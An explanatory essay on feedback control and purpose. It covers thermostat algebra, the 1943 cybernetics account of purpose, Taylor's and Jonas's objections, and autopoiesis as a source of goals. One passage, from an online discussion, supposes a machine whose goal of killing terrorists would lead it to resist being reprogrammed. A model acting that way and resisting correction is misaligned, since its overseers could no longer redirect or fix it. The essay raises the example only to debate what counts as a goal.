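# Whether stacked feedback loops can produce goals, and what supplies their targets

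## How a feedback loop works and why its target needs a source

A feedback loop senses a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to shrink the difference. Thermostats, cruise control in cars, and the mechanisms that keep the human body near 37 °C all work this way. Engineers first put the theory into mathematical form in the 1930s. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied it to living things, and it reached psychology soon after.

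Loops can be arranged in a hierarchy, where the output of one loop sets the target of another. For example, a loop that keeps a car in its lane sets the target for the loops that position the driver's arms. A single thermostat is a regulator, meaning a system that holds a variable within limits despite outside influences, and most people hesitate to credit it with goals of its own. An old question is whether a tall enough stack of regulators would deserve that credit, or would only pass down goals that something else had put in at the top. The answer depends on what supplies the targets.

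### The parts of a loop

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* begins with the standard example of a household furnace controlled by a thermostat. The room temperature is the controlled variable, and a sensor in the thermostat measures it. The householder sets the target with a dial. Engineers also call the target the setpoint, the reference or the desired input. A comparator subtracts the sensed temperature from the target to get the error. When the room is too cold, the error opens a gas valve, the furnace burns, the room warms, and the sensor registers the change, which closes the loop. The feedback is called "negative" because the action counteracts the error that caused it. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as wind, an open door or heat leaking through the roof, is a disturbance.

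In the chapter's example, the air outside stays at 50 °F and the thermostat is set to 55 °F overnight. At 6 a.m. the setting rises to 65 °F. The furnace heats the room to slightly above 65, shuts off, and comes on again when the room cools to slightly below 65. The room gets warmer because the target rose, not because the weather or the house changed.

A loop of this kind works without information about the disturbances. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, notes that a cruise control cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a trailer on the back of the car. It senses only speed, and opens the throttle when speed falls, whatever the cause. But the loop holds steady only what its sensor registers. One of the textbook's writers installed new ovens against the wall that carries his thermostat. The ovens warm the thermostat, so his study gets cold when dinner is baking on a cold day.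 The same chapter retells the story of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees and did so by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

A device can also have a target and control nothing. If each degree of throttle adds 10 miles per hour, a cruise control with no speedometer could set the throttle by dividing the chosen speed by ten. With a setting of 65, the car would go 65 on a level road but 60 on a 1% uphill grade, and the device would not correct the difference. If a speedometer is added and the device moves the throttle a further ten degrees for each mile per hour of error, the same hill slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour. The improvement comes from the loop's gain, which is how much correction it produces for each unit of error.

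### The algebra of one loop

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, built a general theory of behaviour on this diagram. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the loop with four equations, which hold once the loop has settled and while the target and the disturbance stay constant.

| Part | Equation | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Input | p = Ki × Qi | The sensor turns the room temperature, Qi, into a signal, p |
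| Comparator | e = r − p | The error, e, is the target, r, minus the signal |
| Output | Qo = Ko × e | The furnace delivers heat, Qo, in proportion to the error |
| Environment | Qi = Kf × Qo + Kd × D | The furnace and the disturbance, D, together produce the room temperature |

Each K is a constant that converts the amount going into a part into the amount coming out. (The household thermostat above switches its furnace fully on or fully off. The equations describe a smoother device, which gives a little heat for a little error.)

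A signal that travels once round the loop meets three of these constants, Ki, Ko and Kf. Multiplied together they make the loop gain, G, which measures how strongly the signal affects itself by going round. Substituting each equation into the next then gives

p = G × (r − p) + Ki × Kd × D.

Collecting the terms in p gives the result that Powers and colleagues regard as the most important in their theory:

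p = [G / (1 + G)] × r + [Ki × Kd / (1 + G)] × D.

Dividing p by Ki turns the sensed value back into the controlled variable itself. If Ki is 1, the two are the same number.

Suppose temperatures are in degrees Celsius and every constant is 1 except the output gain, Ko, which is 100, so that G is also 100. The target is 20 and the disturbance is −10, which means that the room would be at −10 with the furnace off. Then p = (100 × 20 − 10) / 101 = 1990 / 101, or about 19.7. Following the loop round confirms this. The error is about 0.297, which the furnace multiplies by 100 to add 29.7 degrees, raising the room from −10 to 19.7.

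| Change to the case | Room temperature | Heat from the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.70 | 29.70 |
| The disturbance rises from −10 to 0 | 19.80 | 19.80 |
| The target falls from 20 to 10 | 9.80 | 19.80 |
| The output gain falls from 100 to 50 | 19.41 | 29.41 |
| The output gain falls from 100 to 1 | 5.00 | 15.00 |

If the weather warms by ten degrees, the room warms by only a tenth of a degree, whereas changing the target by ten degrees changes the room's temperature by 9.9 degrees. Halving the gain barely changes the room's temperature, but with almost no gain, it would follow the weather. As G grows, the first bracket in the solution approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so p approaches r regardless of anything else.

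The loop in this case never quite reaches 20 because it produces heat only in response to error. With no error there would be no heat, and the room would start to cool. Caltech's summary of feedback principles states that action in proportion to the error does not by itself bring the error to zero. The usual remedy it gives is integral action, which adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the output until no error is left. The textbook chapter mentions a cruder remedy, raising the target a little. A householder who wants exactly 20 on this day can set the dial to 20.3. A second loop could make that adjustment automatically, but only if it had 20 as its own target.

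The equations contain six variables: p, e, Qo, Qi, r and D. Four equations can determine four of them. The other two, the target and the disturbance, must be given before the calculation starts, so Powers and colleagues call them the loop's two independent variables. The disturbance comes from the weather, the road or the wind, but the equations do not specify where the target comes from. The target is also easy to overlook. Someone who varied the outdoor temperature and recorded the furnace's output would find an inverse relation, about one degree more heat for each degree colder outside, in which the target does not appear. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion, since it makes a control system look like a device that merely responds to stimuli. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, observes that predicting what a thermostat will do requires both the current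 temperature and the target.

Researchers have disagreed about where to put the target when they apply a feedback loop to a person. Marken describes two placements in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Engineers who studied pilots after the Second World War put the target and the comparator in the environment, and treated the pilot as a device that turns a displayed error into a movement. Followers of Powers put both inside the person, and Powers called the engineers' placement the "man-machine blunder". Putting them inside fits people better, because a driver who sees a lower speed limit may slow down, ignore it, or speed up to annoy a passenger, as Cziko notes. But neither placement explains why the target has the value it does.

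### Correcting a forecast and correcting the world

A controller and a forecaster both compare a number with a reading and reduce the gap, but the forecaster changes the number, while the controller changes what is being measured. Suppose that a forecaster expects a room to be at 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 12. The forecaster moves the estimate halfway towards the reading, to 16, then to 14 and 13 at the next two readings, and so on down to 12, while the room stays at the same temperature. A thermostat set at 20 in the same room starts with the same two numbers, but it lights the furnace and warms the room, leaving the target at 20.

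The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on her book of that name. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If either list disagrees with the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and many have used it to distinguish beliefs from desires. Sobel and Copp (2001) oppose that use in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Their objection concerns the analysis of mental states, however, and a thermostat is a simpler case because its wiring diagram shows whether the error goes to the furnace or to the stored number.

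According to *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2018), estimating a system's hidden state in control theory requires observations and a model of how the system behaves. Choosing actions also requires a criterion that describes a goal. Under the separation principle, an engineer can design the best estimator and the best controller independently and then connect them, provided certain conditions hold, including linear dynamics and well-behaved noise. Such an estimator can be finished, and accurate, before anyone has decided what the whole system should achieve.

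The forecaster has a target in the sense that it, like the controller, reduces an error towards zero. But its error can be zero whether the room is at 12 degrees, 20 or −10. Its rule favours none of these temperatures, and its forecast will settle on whichever one the thermometer shows. A controller must have a preferred temperature for the room, and readings from the room can't supply one, however many there are, unless something else makes them bear on what the temperature should be.

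Suppose the thermostat in the earlier example, with its gain of 100 on the −10 day, has a target that behaves like a forecast, moving halfway towards the reading each time the room settles. The first drop is small, from 20 to 19.85. But the room always settles a little below the target, so the target keeps falling. It reaches 5 after about 140 rounds and ends at −10 with the furnace off. The target then matches the room's temperature exactly, but the house is as cold as if it had no heating.

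### The regress

The question of what supplies the target can now take the form of an argument.

1. A loop acts on an error, and an error is a difference between two values, so the comparison needs two values.
2. One of them is the sensed value. If the target simply copies it, the error is zero at every temperature, the loop does nothing, and the disturbance alone decides what happens.
3. The target must therefore come from something other than the current reading of the controlled variable.
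4. Suppose that a second loop supplies it. That loop also acts on an error, so it also needs a target, and steps 1 to 3 apply to it in turn.
5. A third loop above the second puts off the question once more, and no real system contains an endless series of loops.
6. So at least one target, the top target, comes from something other than a higher loop.

Cziko illustrates the same regress with the example of a Mr Smith, who is walking down the street to buy a newspaper. He wants to see the closing share prices because he is trying to accumulate wealth, which he wants because he hopes to retire in comfort at sixty. In Powers's theory, each "why" leads one level up a hierarchy of loops in the nervous system. Cziko remarks that if a persistent child keeps asking why, sooner or later the only answer left is "because".

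Two of the steps can be challenged. Step 1 assumes that every loop contains a comparator with a stored target, which some theorists deny. Step 5 overlooks rings, in which two loops set each other's targets and neither is at the top. The targets in a ring still need a source. If no target enters from outside, their values can only come from how the loops are connected and the disturbances that act on them, which makes the source the system's own dynamics rather than a higher loop.

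Yin opens with Thomas Aquinas, who reasoned that things without knowledge reach an end only if someone with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow, and concluded that God directs nature. Step 6 establishes only that the target needs a source other than another loop above. That source may or may not be a mind.

Practical accounts of control, like philosophical ones, often list goal-setting as a separate job. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) includes a "goal-setter" alongside the unit that decides on corrections and the effector that carries them out, and notes that feedback diagrams sometimes leave out the goals and the comparison. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes the ability to set and reset goals from a working control loop, and calls for both.

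Writers have proposed seven places where the regress might stop. The most obvious is a designer or user, such as a driver who presses the "set" button to make 65 miles per hour the cruise control's target. A second is the needs of a living system, which must keep its temperature and blood sugar within certain limits or die. A third is inheritance, and *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes the goals of simple biological systems as genetically determined, constant across a species and fixed for life. A fourth is learning, and the textbook chapter mentions thermostats that use a motion detector to work out from a household's habits what temperature it will want, and when.

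The remaining three candidates are less like a dial. A target may be a prediction that the system acts to make true. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Bayesian thermostat" of this kind, in which the desired temperature is a parameter in the device's model of its world. A target may also lie in the system's own dynamics, if the system tends to return to a certain state after a disturbance, whether or not any part of it represents that state. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) treats the steady state of a randomly fluctuating system as a set-point in this way. Or the target may belong to the description of an observer who finds it useful to speak of the system as aiming at a value, in which case there is no further fact about what put the value there.

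## The view that negative feedback is already purpose

The founders of cybernetics defined purpose so that a single feedback loop can have it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that a machine that uses its own error to correct its behavior is purposeful, and that the same analysis covers machines, animals and people. By this standard, a thermostat has a purpose no matter who or what set its dial.

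Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would calculate where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the difference between the current state and an intended one. Negative feedback was already an old technique, which Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, traces to a water clock of the third century BC that kept the water in a vessel at a constant level, as a toilet tank does. The paper's new claim was that human and animal purposes work the same way.

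### The classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues call any change in an object relative to its surroundings "behaviour", whatever the object's internal structure, and divide behaviour four times. Each row of the table after the first divides only the behaviour in the middle column of the row above.

| Basis of the division | Divided further | Left undivided |
|---|---|---|
| Where the energy comes from | Active: the object supplies the energy for its own movement | Passive: a thrown object, or a bird soaring on the wind |
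| Whether there is a goal | Purposeful: a torpedo that seeks its target | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Whether signals from the goal arrive during the movement | Feedback, or "teleological": the same torpedo | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Whether the object extrapolates | Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse is about to be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following whatever attracts it |

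Predictive behaviour can be ranked by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and using a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. The three authors thought it likely that a rat or a dog cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates people from other mammals. They therefore distinguished the amoeba from the archer by how well each predicts, and none of their divisions concerns where a goal came from.

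"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, that condition is contact with a ship. A clock's maker had a purpose and its hands move in an orderly way, but they move towards no final state. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that its movement has no direction. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but it can also fire at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. The torpedo differs from all three because its own mechanism keeps turning it towards the target. The paper calls such machines, or servomechanisms, "intrinsically purposeful".

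Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposeful behaviour with feedback "teleological", a provocative choice because scientists had largely abandoned teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. Teleology seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, and their account removed that requirement. The torpedo's rudder responds to the present difference between its course and the direction of the ship, so nothing in the future acts on it. They conclude that teleological behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Its opposite is behaviour without such control, and it can be fully deterministic.

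The snake's strike seems to be an exception, since it is purposeful but too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the muscles and correct it. Yet the authors also hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, which for the snake is before the strike.

Their evidence that human action runs on feedback comes from patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient has no obvious difficulty at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he swings it from side to side, more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light can fail in the same way if it overcorrects. Suppose a hand is 10 cm too far to the left. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the hand goes 5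 cm too far to the right, then 2.5 cm too far to the left, and soon settles. If each correction is 2.2 times the error, the hand goes 12 cm too far to the right, then 14.4 cm too far to the left, and misses by more each time.

Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest on this basis that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They support this with a resemblance but no measurements, and the resemblance concerns how a hand reaches its goal. The patient got the goal from whoever asked him to lift the glass. The case is also a problem for anyone who judges purpose by results, because he spills the water and nobody thinks that was his aim.

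### Is the purpose a fact or an interpretation?

Under the 1943 definition, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", so purpose depends at least partly on an interpreter. But if a torpedo is "intrinsically" purposeful, it should be purposeful however anyone interprets it.

The authors acknowledged that the definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action, where they considered purpose "a physiological fact". A person who decides to drink selects the goal of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the right muscles contract without any further decision. They argued that stimulating the motor regions of the brain sets off a movement but not a purpose, and thought this was why such experiments had explained so little about voluntary action.

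This is a good reason to think that people really have purposes, but a torpedo has no awareness of deciding anything. The argument applies to the torpedo only if a human purpose consists in some internal state that guides movement by error, so that a machine could have a state of the same kind. Finding such a state requires looking inside, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses a method that leaves out internal structure. The stricter definition at the end of the paper still measures error from a final state "interpreted as the purpose". If that interpretation is optional, the torpedo has a purpose only for people who choose to describe it that way. Later theorists have formalized this possibility in theorems.

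### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper seven years later, in the journal that had published it. Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, summarises his argument as a dilemma. Either the paper defined "purpose" so broadly that it fitted any behaviour, or it kept the definition narrower only by attributing to the machine something that a human observer had inferred.

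Some of Taylor's objections concern definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if others moved around it. This is a minor problem, since Rosenblueth and colleagues had already said that the word was too broad to be useful until adjectives narrowed it. He also noted that they never defined "correlation", which matters more because they used the term to define a goal. In two of his examples, a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite correlation in time with another event, and a submarine on a cable behind a boat keeps a definite correlation in space with another object, yet neither seems to have a goal.

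Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year that neither example is a servomechanism working by negative feedback. Hayles objects that to show this they had to discuss the internal structure of the clock and the submarine, which their original method excluded. That is a fair criticism of the method, but the examples still fail, and an observer could learn a good deal from outside by interfering. If someone stops the clock for an hour on New Year's Eve and restarts it, nothing in the clock will bring the breakdown back to midnight. The submarine is harder to rule out, because if a current pushes it aside, the cable pulls it back into line. But the energy for that pull comes entirely from the boat's engine, so the submarine's behaviour is passive and is excluded at the first division in the table.

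Taylor's stronger objection was the compass needle, which swings back to north when pushed aside. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle's movement as passive but conceded that it seemed "desirable" to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. This contradicts their 1943 classification, in which only active behaviour can be purposeful. If the needle's movement is purposeful, so is that of a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, and there is no longer a reason to exclude the submarine.

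Von Glasersfeld gives a better answer than they did. The external magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device compares what it senses with its own reference value. Taylor had left out this comparison. He described negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing, which makes the needle and the thermostat look alike.

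But the answer changes the original account. In 1943 the goal was typically something in the world, such as a ship, that sent signals to the machine. For von Glasersfeld, who follows Powers here, the goal is a representation inside the device of the state it is to reach. His version better accounts for goals that nothing in the world matches. A person can search a drawer for a key that is in another room, and a thermostat can run a weak furnace all night for a temperature that the house never reaches. Both have a target, although neither reaches a final condition of correlation with anything.

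The reply's best-known example, which Cziko quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls guide the car. The analysis of the steering need not differ. But their description already includes the purpose. An observer who saw only the movements might wonder whether the car was meant to hit the man, frighten him or keep him in view, and would have to see what it did when it caught up.

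According to Hayles, Taylor argued in his rejoinder that external observation alone cannot reliably distinguish purpose from chance. This is right about a single observation but much weaker about many. If the man chooses left or right at random at ten junctions and the car follows him every time, a car turning at random would match him only once in 1,024 chases. A trailer on a long rope would also match him, so the observer must still find out whether the car supplies its own power and corrects its own course, which an engineer can check. The reply, with von Glasersfeld's amendment, therefore meets the objection that "purpose" must apply to everything.

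It does less to show that a servomechanism's goal is a purpose in the ordinary sense. Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose himself, and he gave one in his rejoinder, based on belief and desire. He used both words broadly. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. A belief of this kind is close to a readiness to act, and a defender of the 1943 paper could ask why a thermostat's wiring does not count as such a belief. Taylor evidently thought it did not, but observing cars or torpedoes would not settle the matter, because the two sides could agree about everything such machines do.

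He also pointed out that the cyberneticists' thesis was old. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had discussed a nearly identical view in 1917, whose examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Perry's own provisional definition required an agent's expectation to help determine the action, which brings it closer to Taylor's.

### Later versions of the view

More recent defenders have put less weight on the final condition and more on what happens when circumstances vary. In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint suggests that an agent is a device that creates a feedback loop between itself and the world, and whose behaviour moves the whole system, device and surroundings together, towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. Requiring a wide variety of environments rules out the New Year's Eve clock, which stops at midnight only if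 everything goes exactly one way.

Flint compares three designs for a self-driving car. If the builder knows the route and everything on it exactly, they can program every turn in advance, and the car needs no feedback. If there is other traffic, the car can follow fixed rules based on its sensor readings, such as moving left when a vehicle comes too close on the right. Flint calls this an adaptive system and puts the thermostat in the same class. The third car simulates many possible plans, picks one that works, carries it out and then observes the road again. It contains two feedback processes, one that moves the search towards a good plan and one that moves the car towards its destination.

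This is a small stack of loops, and the inner loop has a target only because the outer one does. A plan counts as good if it gets the car to its destination without a crash, and that destination is set before the search begins. Flint's argument does not depend on who chose the destination.

The argument also does not require the system to plan. Flint points out that a tree, as far as anyone knows, runs no internal search, yet it grows less where something blocks the light, replaces a lost limb and redirects its roots when its water supply moves. Flint thinks no machine is as robust. Flint's view of planning differs from that of the 1943 paper, which treated higher orders of prediction as the mark of more advanced behaviour, and differs even more from Taylor's. Flint sees beliefs as a by-product of building an adaptive system with separate perception and planning, and thinks a system built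 differently can adapt without them.

Richard Kennaway, who applies Powers's control theory to living things, defended a similar position in an online discussion of an imaginary robot that shoots a laser at anything blue. Another participant denied that the robot had a goal, because it would let someone fit a colour-reversing lens over its camera or rewrite its program, whereas a machine with the goal of killing terrorists would resist anyone who tried to make it build cars instead. Kennaway answered that the robot does have a goal. The number of blue objects is the controlled variable, its target is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. The robot lacks the further goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects, though its designers may have that goal.

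The two can differ in ordinary devices. In the study where the ovens warm the thermostat, the loop reaches its goal but the householder does not. Gordon Pask, a cyberneticist whom von Glasersfeld cites, held, however, that a machine with a purpose for it also has a purpose in it. On Pask's usage, a clock has the purpose of telling the time. Nearly every machine is then purposeful, and feedback has no special role.

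Kennaway held that the robot is a control system because of its environment, in which shooting blue objects destroys them. The other participant objected that the robot's program contains no controlled variable for the number of blue objects, only an instruction to fire on seeing blue. Kennaway replied that the robot consists of a single control system and contains no representation of any part of itself. He admitted that the example was as close as possible to a mere reflex and offered the thermostat as a clearer case. The other participant accepted the thermostat as a control system but still rejected the robot.

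### Why the source of the target does not matter on this view

Under the 1943 definitions, the origin of a target does not affect whether behaviour is purposeful. Suppose two thermostats are set to 20 degrees, one by a householder and the other by a cat brushing against the dial. Both heat their rooms and correct for open windows in the same way, so both have the same purpose. The householder's wish to be comfortable is a separate purpose that belongs to a different system.

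On this view, a second loop that turned the thermostat's dial would also be purposeful, but it would not make the thermostat more purposeful. A hierarchy of loops would therefore have goals at every level, and the top target would need no special origin to count as a goal. The chain of loops setting each other's targets would still have to end somewhere, but where it ended would matter only for explaining what caused the targets.

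This position gets some support from how people think about human wants. Hunger has an evolutionary history, and a taste for a certain food may come from a person's parents, but people still regard both as the person's own. A defender can therefore ask why an outside origin should disqualify a machine's goals when it doesn't disqualify a person's.

The position does not explain why a target has one value and not another. The early cyberneticists left that question open, as Cziko notes in *The Things We Do*. Some critics think the answer affects whether the purpose is genuine. Von Glasersfeld accepts that a thermostat has a purpose even though a user always sets its reference value. But he contrasts it with a prisoner planning an escape, who himself constructs a picture of freedom from past experience and makes it his goal. He quotes Gertrudis van de Vijver's stronger requirement that a genuine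 purposive system must construct the representation of its purpose itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas, who attacked the 1943 paper, thought only a being with needs could have ends of its own.

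## The view that only a living system has a target of its own

Hans Jonas denied that hitting a ship is a homing torpedo's goal, though he did not dispute Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account of how the torpedo homes in on the ship. In a critique published in 1953, he argued that the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it, and that only something that must work to stay in existence can have a purpose of its own. If he was right, the chain of loops that set each other's targets ends in the needs of a living body.

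Jonas, a German philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, objected when the founders of cybernetics offered it as an explanation of life and mind. He was content to leave its merits as a special science to specialists, as Sachs notes in *Naturalized Teleology* (2022). In *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, Nahas (2025) connects Jonas's critique with his lifelong fear of the destructive power of technology.

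### The pilot and the commander

Jonas's argument starts with a torpedo that has a human pilot inside. The pilot intends to hit a ship, and the hull, engine and rudder are his means of doing so. We wouldn't say that the pilot and the torpedo have merged into a single thing with a purpose. If the pilot climbed out before the launch, the purpose would go with him.

An engineer then replaces the pilot with a regulator that connects a sensor to the rudder, and the torpedo steers as well as before. The sensor only registers a signal, the connection only passes it on and the rudder only turns, so none of the parts pursues the ship. Any purpose in the torpedo would have to belong to the whole arrangement of sensor, connection and rudder. Jonas thought this made no sense, because the whole torpedo did not have the purpose while the pilot was on board and could not have acquired one when a part without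 purposes replaced him.

A cyberneticist could reply that the pilot's purpose was itself only a feedback loop from his eyes to his hands. Jonas answered that this loop explains how the pilot keeps the torpedo on course but not why he steers at that ship. Often he is following an order, and Jonas allowed that a feedback description suits such a pilot fairly well, because the commander is using him as a tool. But the commander's purpose remains unexplained. If the commander is also following orders, the same question applies to whoever gave them, and Jonas thought that it stopped only at "ultimate concerns; the ends by which we live". He concluded that the cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one.

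Suppose a submarine's crew dies a minute after firing a homing torpedo. The torpedo still has its goal under the 1943 definition, because it still corrects its course towards the ship. Jonas's definition implies that nobody has that purpose any longer, and that the torpedo is a tool its users have left running.

The pilot's ability to climb out doesn't show that the controlling part has to be a person. A mechanic could unscrew the regulator and fit it to another torpedo, which would then seek out ships. In both cases the purpose, if there is one, goes with the controlling part. A better contrast is that the pilot still wants his dinner when he has no torpedo to steer, whereas the regulator does nothing until someone connects it again.

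### Need and emotion

Jonas explained this difference by need. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, an animal dies if it stops replacing the matter in its body. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because an organism is both independent of its surroundings and dependent on them. For him, every organism's first goal is to continue existing, which is a goal because nothing guarantees it.

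The cyberneticists described an animal in terms of sensing and moving, joined by a feedback loop. Jonas held that emotion comes between the two. An animal feels its needs as hunger, fear or desire, which turn things in the world into goals. A hungry dog that smells meat goes looking for it, but after a large meal the same dog may stay where it is, though its nose and legs work equally well. In the torpedo, the sensor connects straight to the rudder, with nothing in between that could make the ship a goal.

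An engineer can reproduce part of this with a second loop. If a robot's battery level determines whether it heads for its charging point, the robot will also respond to the same signal differently at different times. So if an emotion were only a state that changes the targets of other loops, two stacked loops would be enough to produce one. Jonas must have meant more than that. A dog that finds no food starves, and he thought the dog's hunger expresses its concern about this. A robot with a flat battery only stops, and it will run again if someone charges it.

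Jonas also objected to the comparison Rosenblueth and colleagues had drawn between the patient who spills his water and a machine that overcorrects. He argued that the patient fails because he wants to drink and can't, while an oscillating machine fails only in the eyes of someone who wanted it to work. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem, whom Nahas groups with Jonas, argued similarly that illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors tell them they are, and he thought a machine could not be diseased.

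### What makes an animal more than its parts

The torpedo argument looks unsafe where it moves from parts that don't pursue the ship to a whole that doesn't either. A single neuron has no goal and fires whenever its inputs are strong enough. None of the neurons in Mr Smith's head is trying to buy a newspaper. If parts without goals could never make up a whole with goals, Mr Smith would have no goals. Jonas therefore has to say what makes an animal a different kind of whole from a torpedo.

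Jonas's own answer relies on inner experience. He imagined an observer who knows all the laws of physics and the position of every particle, but has no body. This observer would see matter flow into a region, stay for a while and flow out again, and would have no reason to regard the region as an individual. Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life", meaning that people know organisms are individuals because they are organisms themselves.

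A person's experience is good evidence that the person has purposes. It is weaker evidence that a maple tree or an amoeba has them, because that inference relies on the organism's resemblance to people, and Jonas's method gives no independent test of which resemblances count. Someone who found a robot's behaviour familiar enough could attribute purposes to the robot in the same way. Nahas and Sachs both doubt that biology can be based on this method.

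Sachs thinks that it doesn't need to. Jonas was right that feedback is the wrong kind of circular causation, Sachs argues, but biologists and philosophers have since described another kind that fits organisms and leaves out torpedoes. They call it closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that directs a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. A car engine's cylinder is one, since it makes the burning fuel push the piston instead of expanding in all directions. As Nahas reports the definition, a set of constraints is closed if it meets two conditions:

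1. Each constraint in the set depends for its existence on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on it.

The brainstem, lungs and heart give a simplified example. The brainstem drives breathing, the lungs put oxygen into the blood, and the heart pumps that blood to the brainstem, to the lungs and to its own muscle. None of these organs changes much during a single heartbeat, but if one stops, the others die within several minutes.

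The torpedo's parts also form a circle. The sensor's signal moves the rudder, the rudder changes the course, and the new course changes the signal. But each part alters only what the next part does. The sensor remains intact if the rudder jams, and the components could sit in separate boxes for years and still work once assembled. They form a unit because an engineer had a use for them. An animal's parts, by contrast, keep one another in existence, which is why the animal is a unit. A neuron, for example, dies within minutes without a blood supply.

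Closure also explains how an organism can have a goal even though a single neuron has none. On this account, each part of an organism has a function, which is whatever it contributes to keeping the whole going, but only the whole has a goal. This is a better answer than the one from experience, since anyone can check it by removing a part and seeing what happens to the rest. However, it establishes only that the animal is one thing. Showing that the animal has a goal requires a further premise, that the continued existence of such a thing is its goal.

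### Self-production as a source of targets

The best-known theory of this kind came from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In 1972 they coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for a network of processes that continually makes its own components and marks itself off from its surroundings. The standard example is a cell, whose membrane holds in the chemicals that rebuild it. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had already described organisms as systems that keep certain essential variables, such as blood sugar, within the limits of survival. Nahas observes that Maturana and Varela in effect made the organism's own unity the essential variable.

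They held that talk of purpose adds nothing once a biologist has explained how the processes in a cell produce one another, and they did not conclude that organisms have purposes. Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas, and his paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, treats living things as purposive. He had changed only his view of what first-person experience can prove, not the theory of autopoiesis. Nahas concludes from this that showing how organisms differ from machines does not by itself show that organisms have goals.

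López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to close this gap by definition. They call a system autonomous if it produces and repairs the constraints it needs to continue. Such a system is precarious because it breaks down if the repairs stop, so some events preserve it and others destroy it. They define goal-directedness as the tendency of an autonomous system to maintain, recover or create the conditions in which it can survive. A thermostat, a hurricane and a cell can all behave stably, but the thermostat's standard of success comes from a user, while the cell's comes from what it needs to remain a cell.

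A cell that must absorb sugar to rebuild its enzymes eventually falls apart if its sugar stays below a certain level, because the enzymes decay faster than the cell replaces them. Suppose the cell also rebuilds a regulator that increases sugar intake whenever the level drops below a target. That target need not have come from any higher loop. If it were far too low, the cell would die, and the regulator would disappear with it.

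This stops the regress of targets because no part of the cell has to store the value "alive" or compare the cell's present state with it. Survival limits which targets can last, but it does not pick out a value within those limits. Humans survive with a body temperature near 37 °C, and most birds survive with one a few degrees higher. Why each has its own temperature needs a further explanation, such as the history of its species.

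Targets can also change within the limits. Canguilhem held that an organism can create new set points when its circumstances change. In a fever, for example, the body raises its own temperature target during an infection. His student Gilbert Simondon argued that stability is therefore a means for an organism and not its end. Ashby had compared an organism's essential variables to dials that a ship's crew must keep within a safe range. Simondon objected to comparisons of this kind on the grounds that a living thing also solves problems by rebuilding itself, as if the ship could change which dials it had. He remarked that a system in perfectly stable equilibrium is dead, having used up its potential for change.

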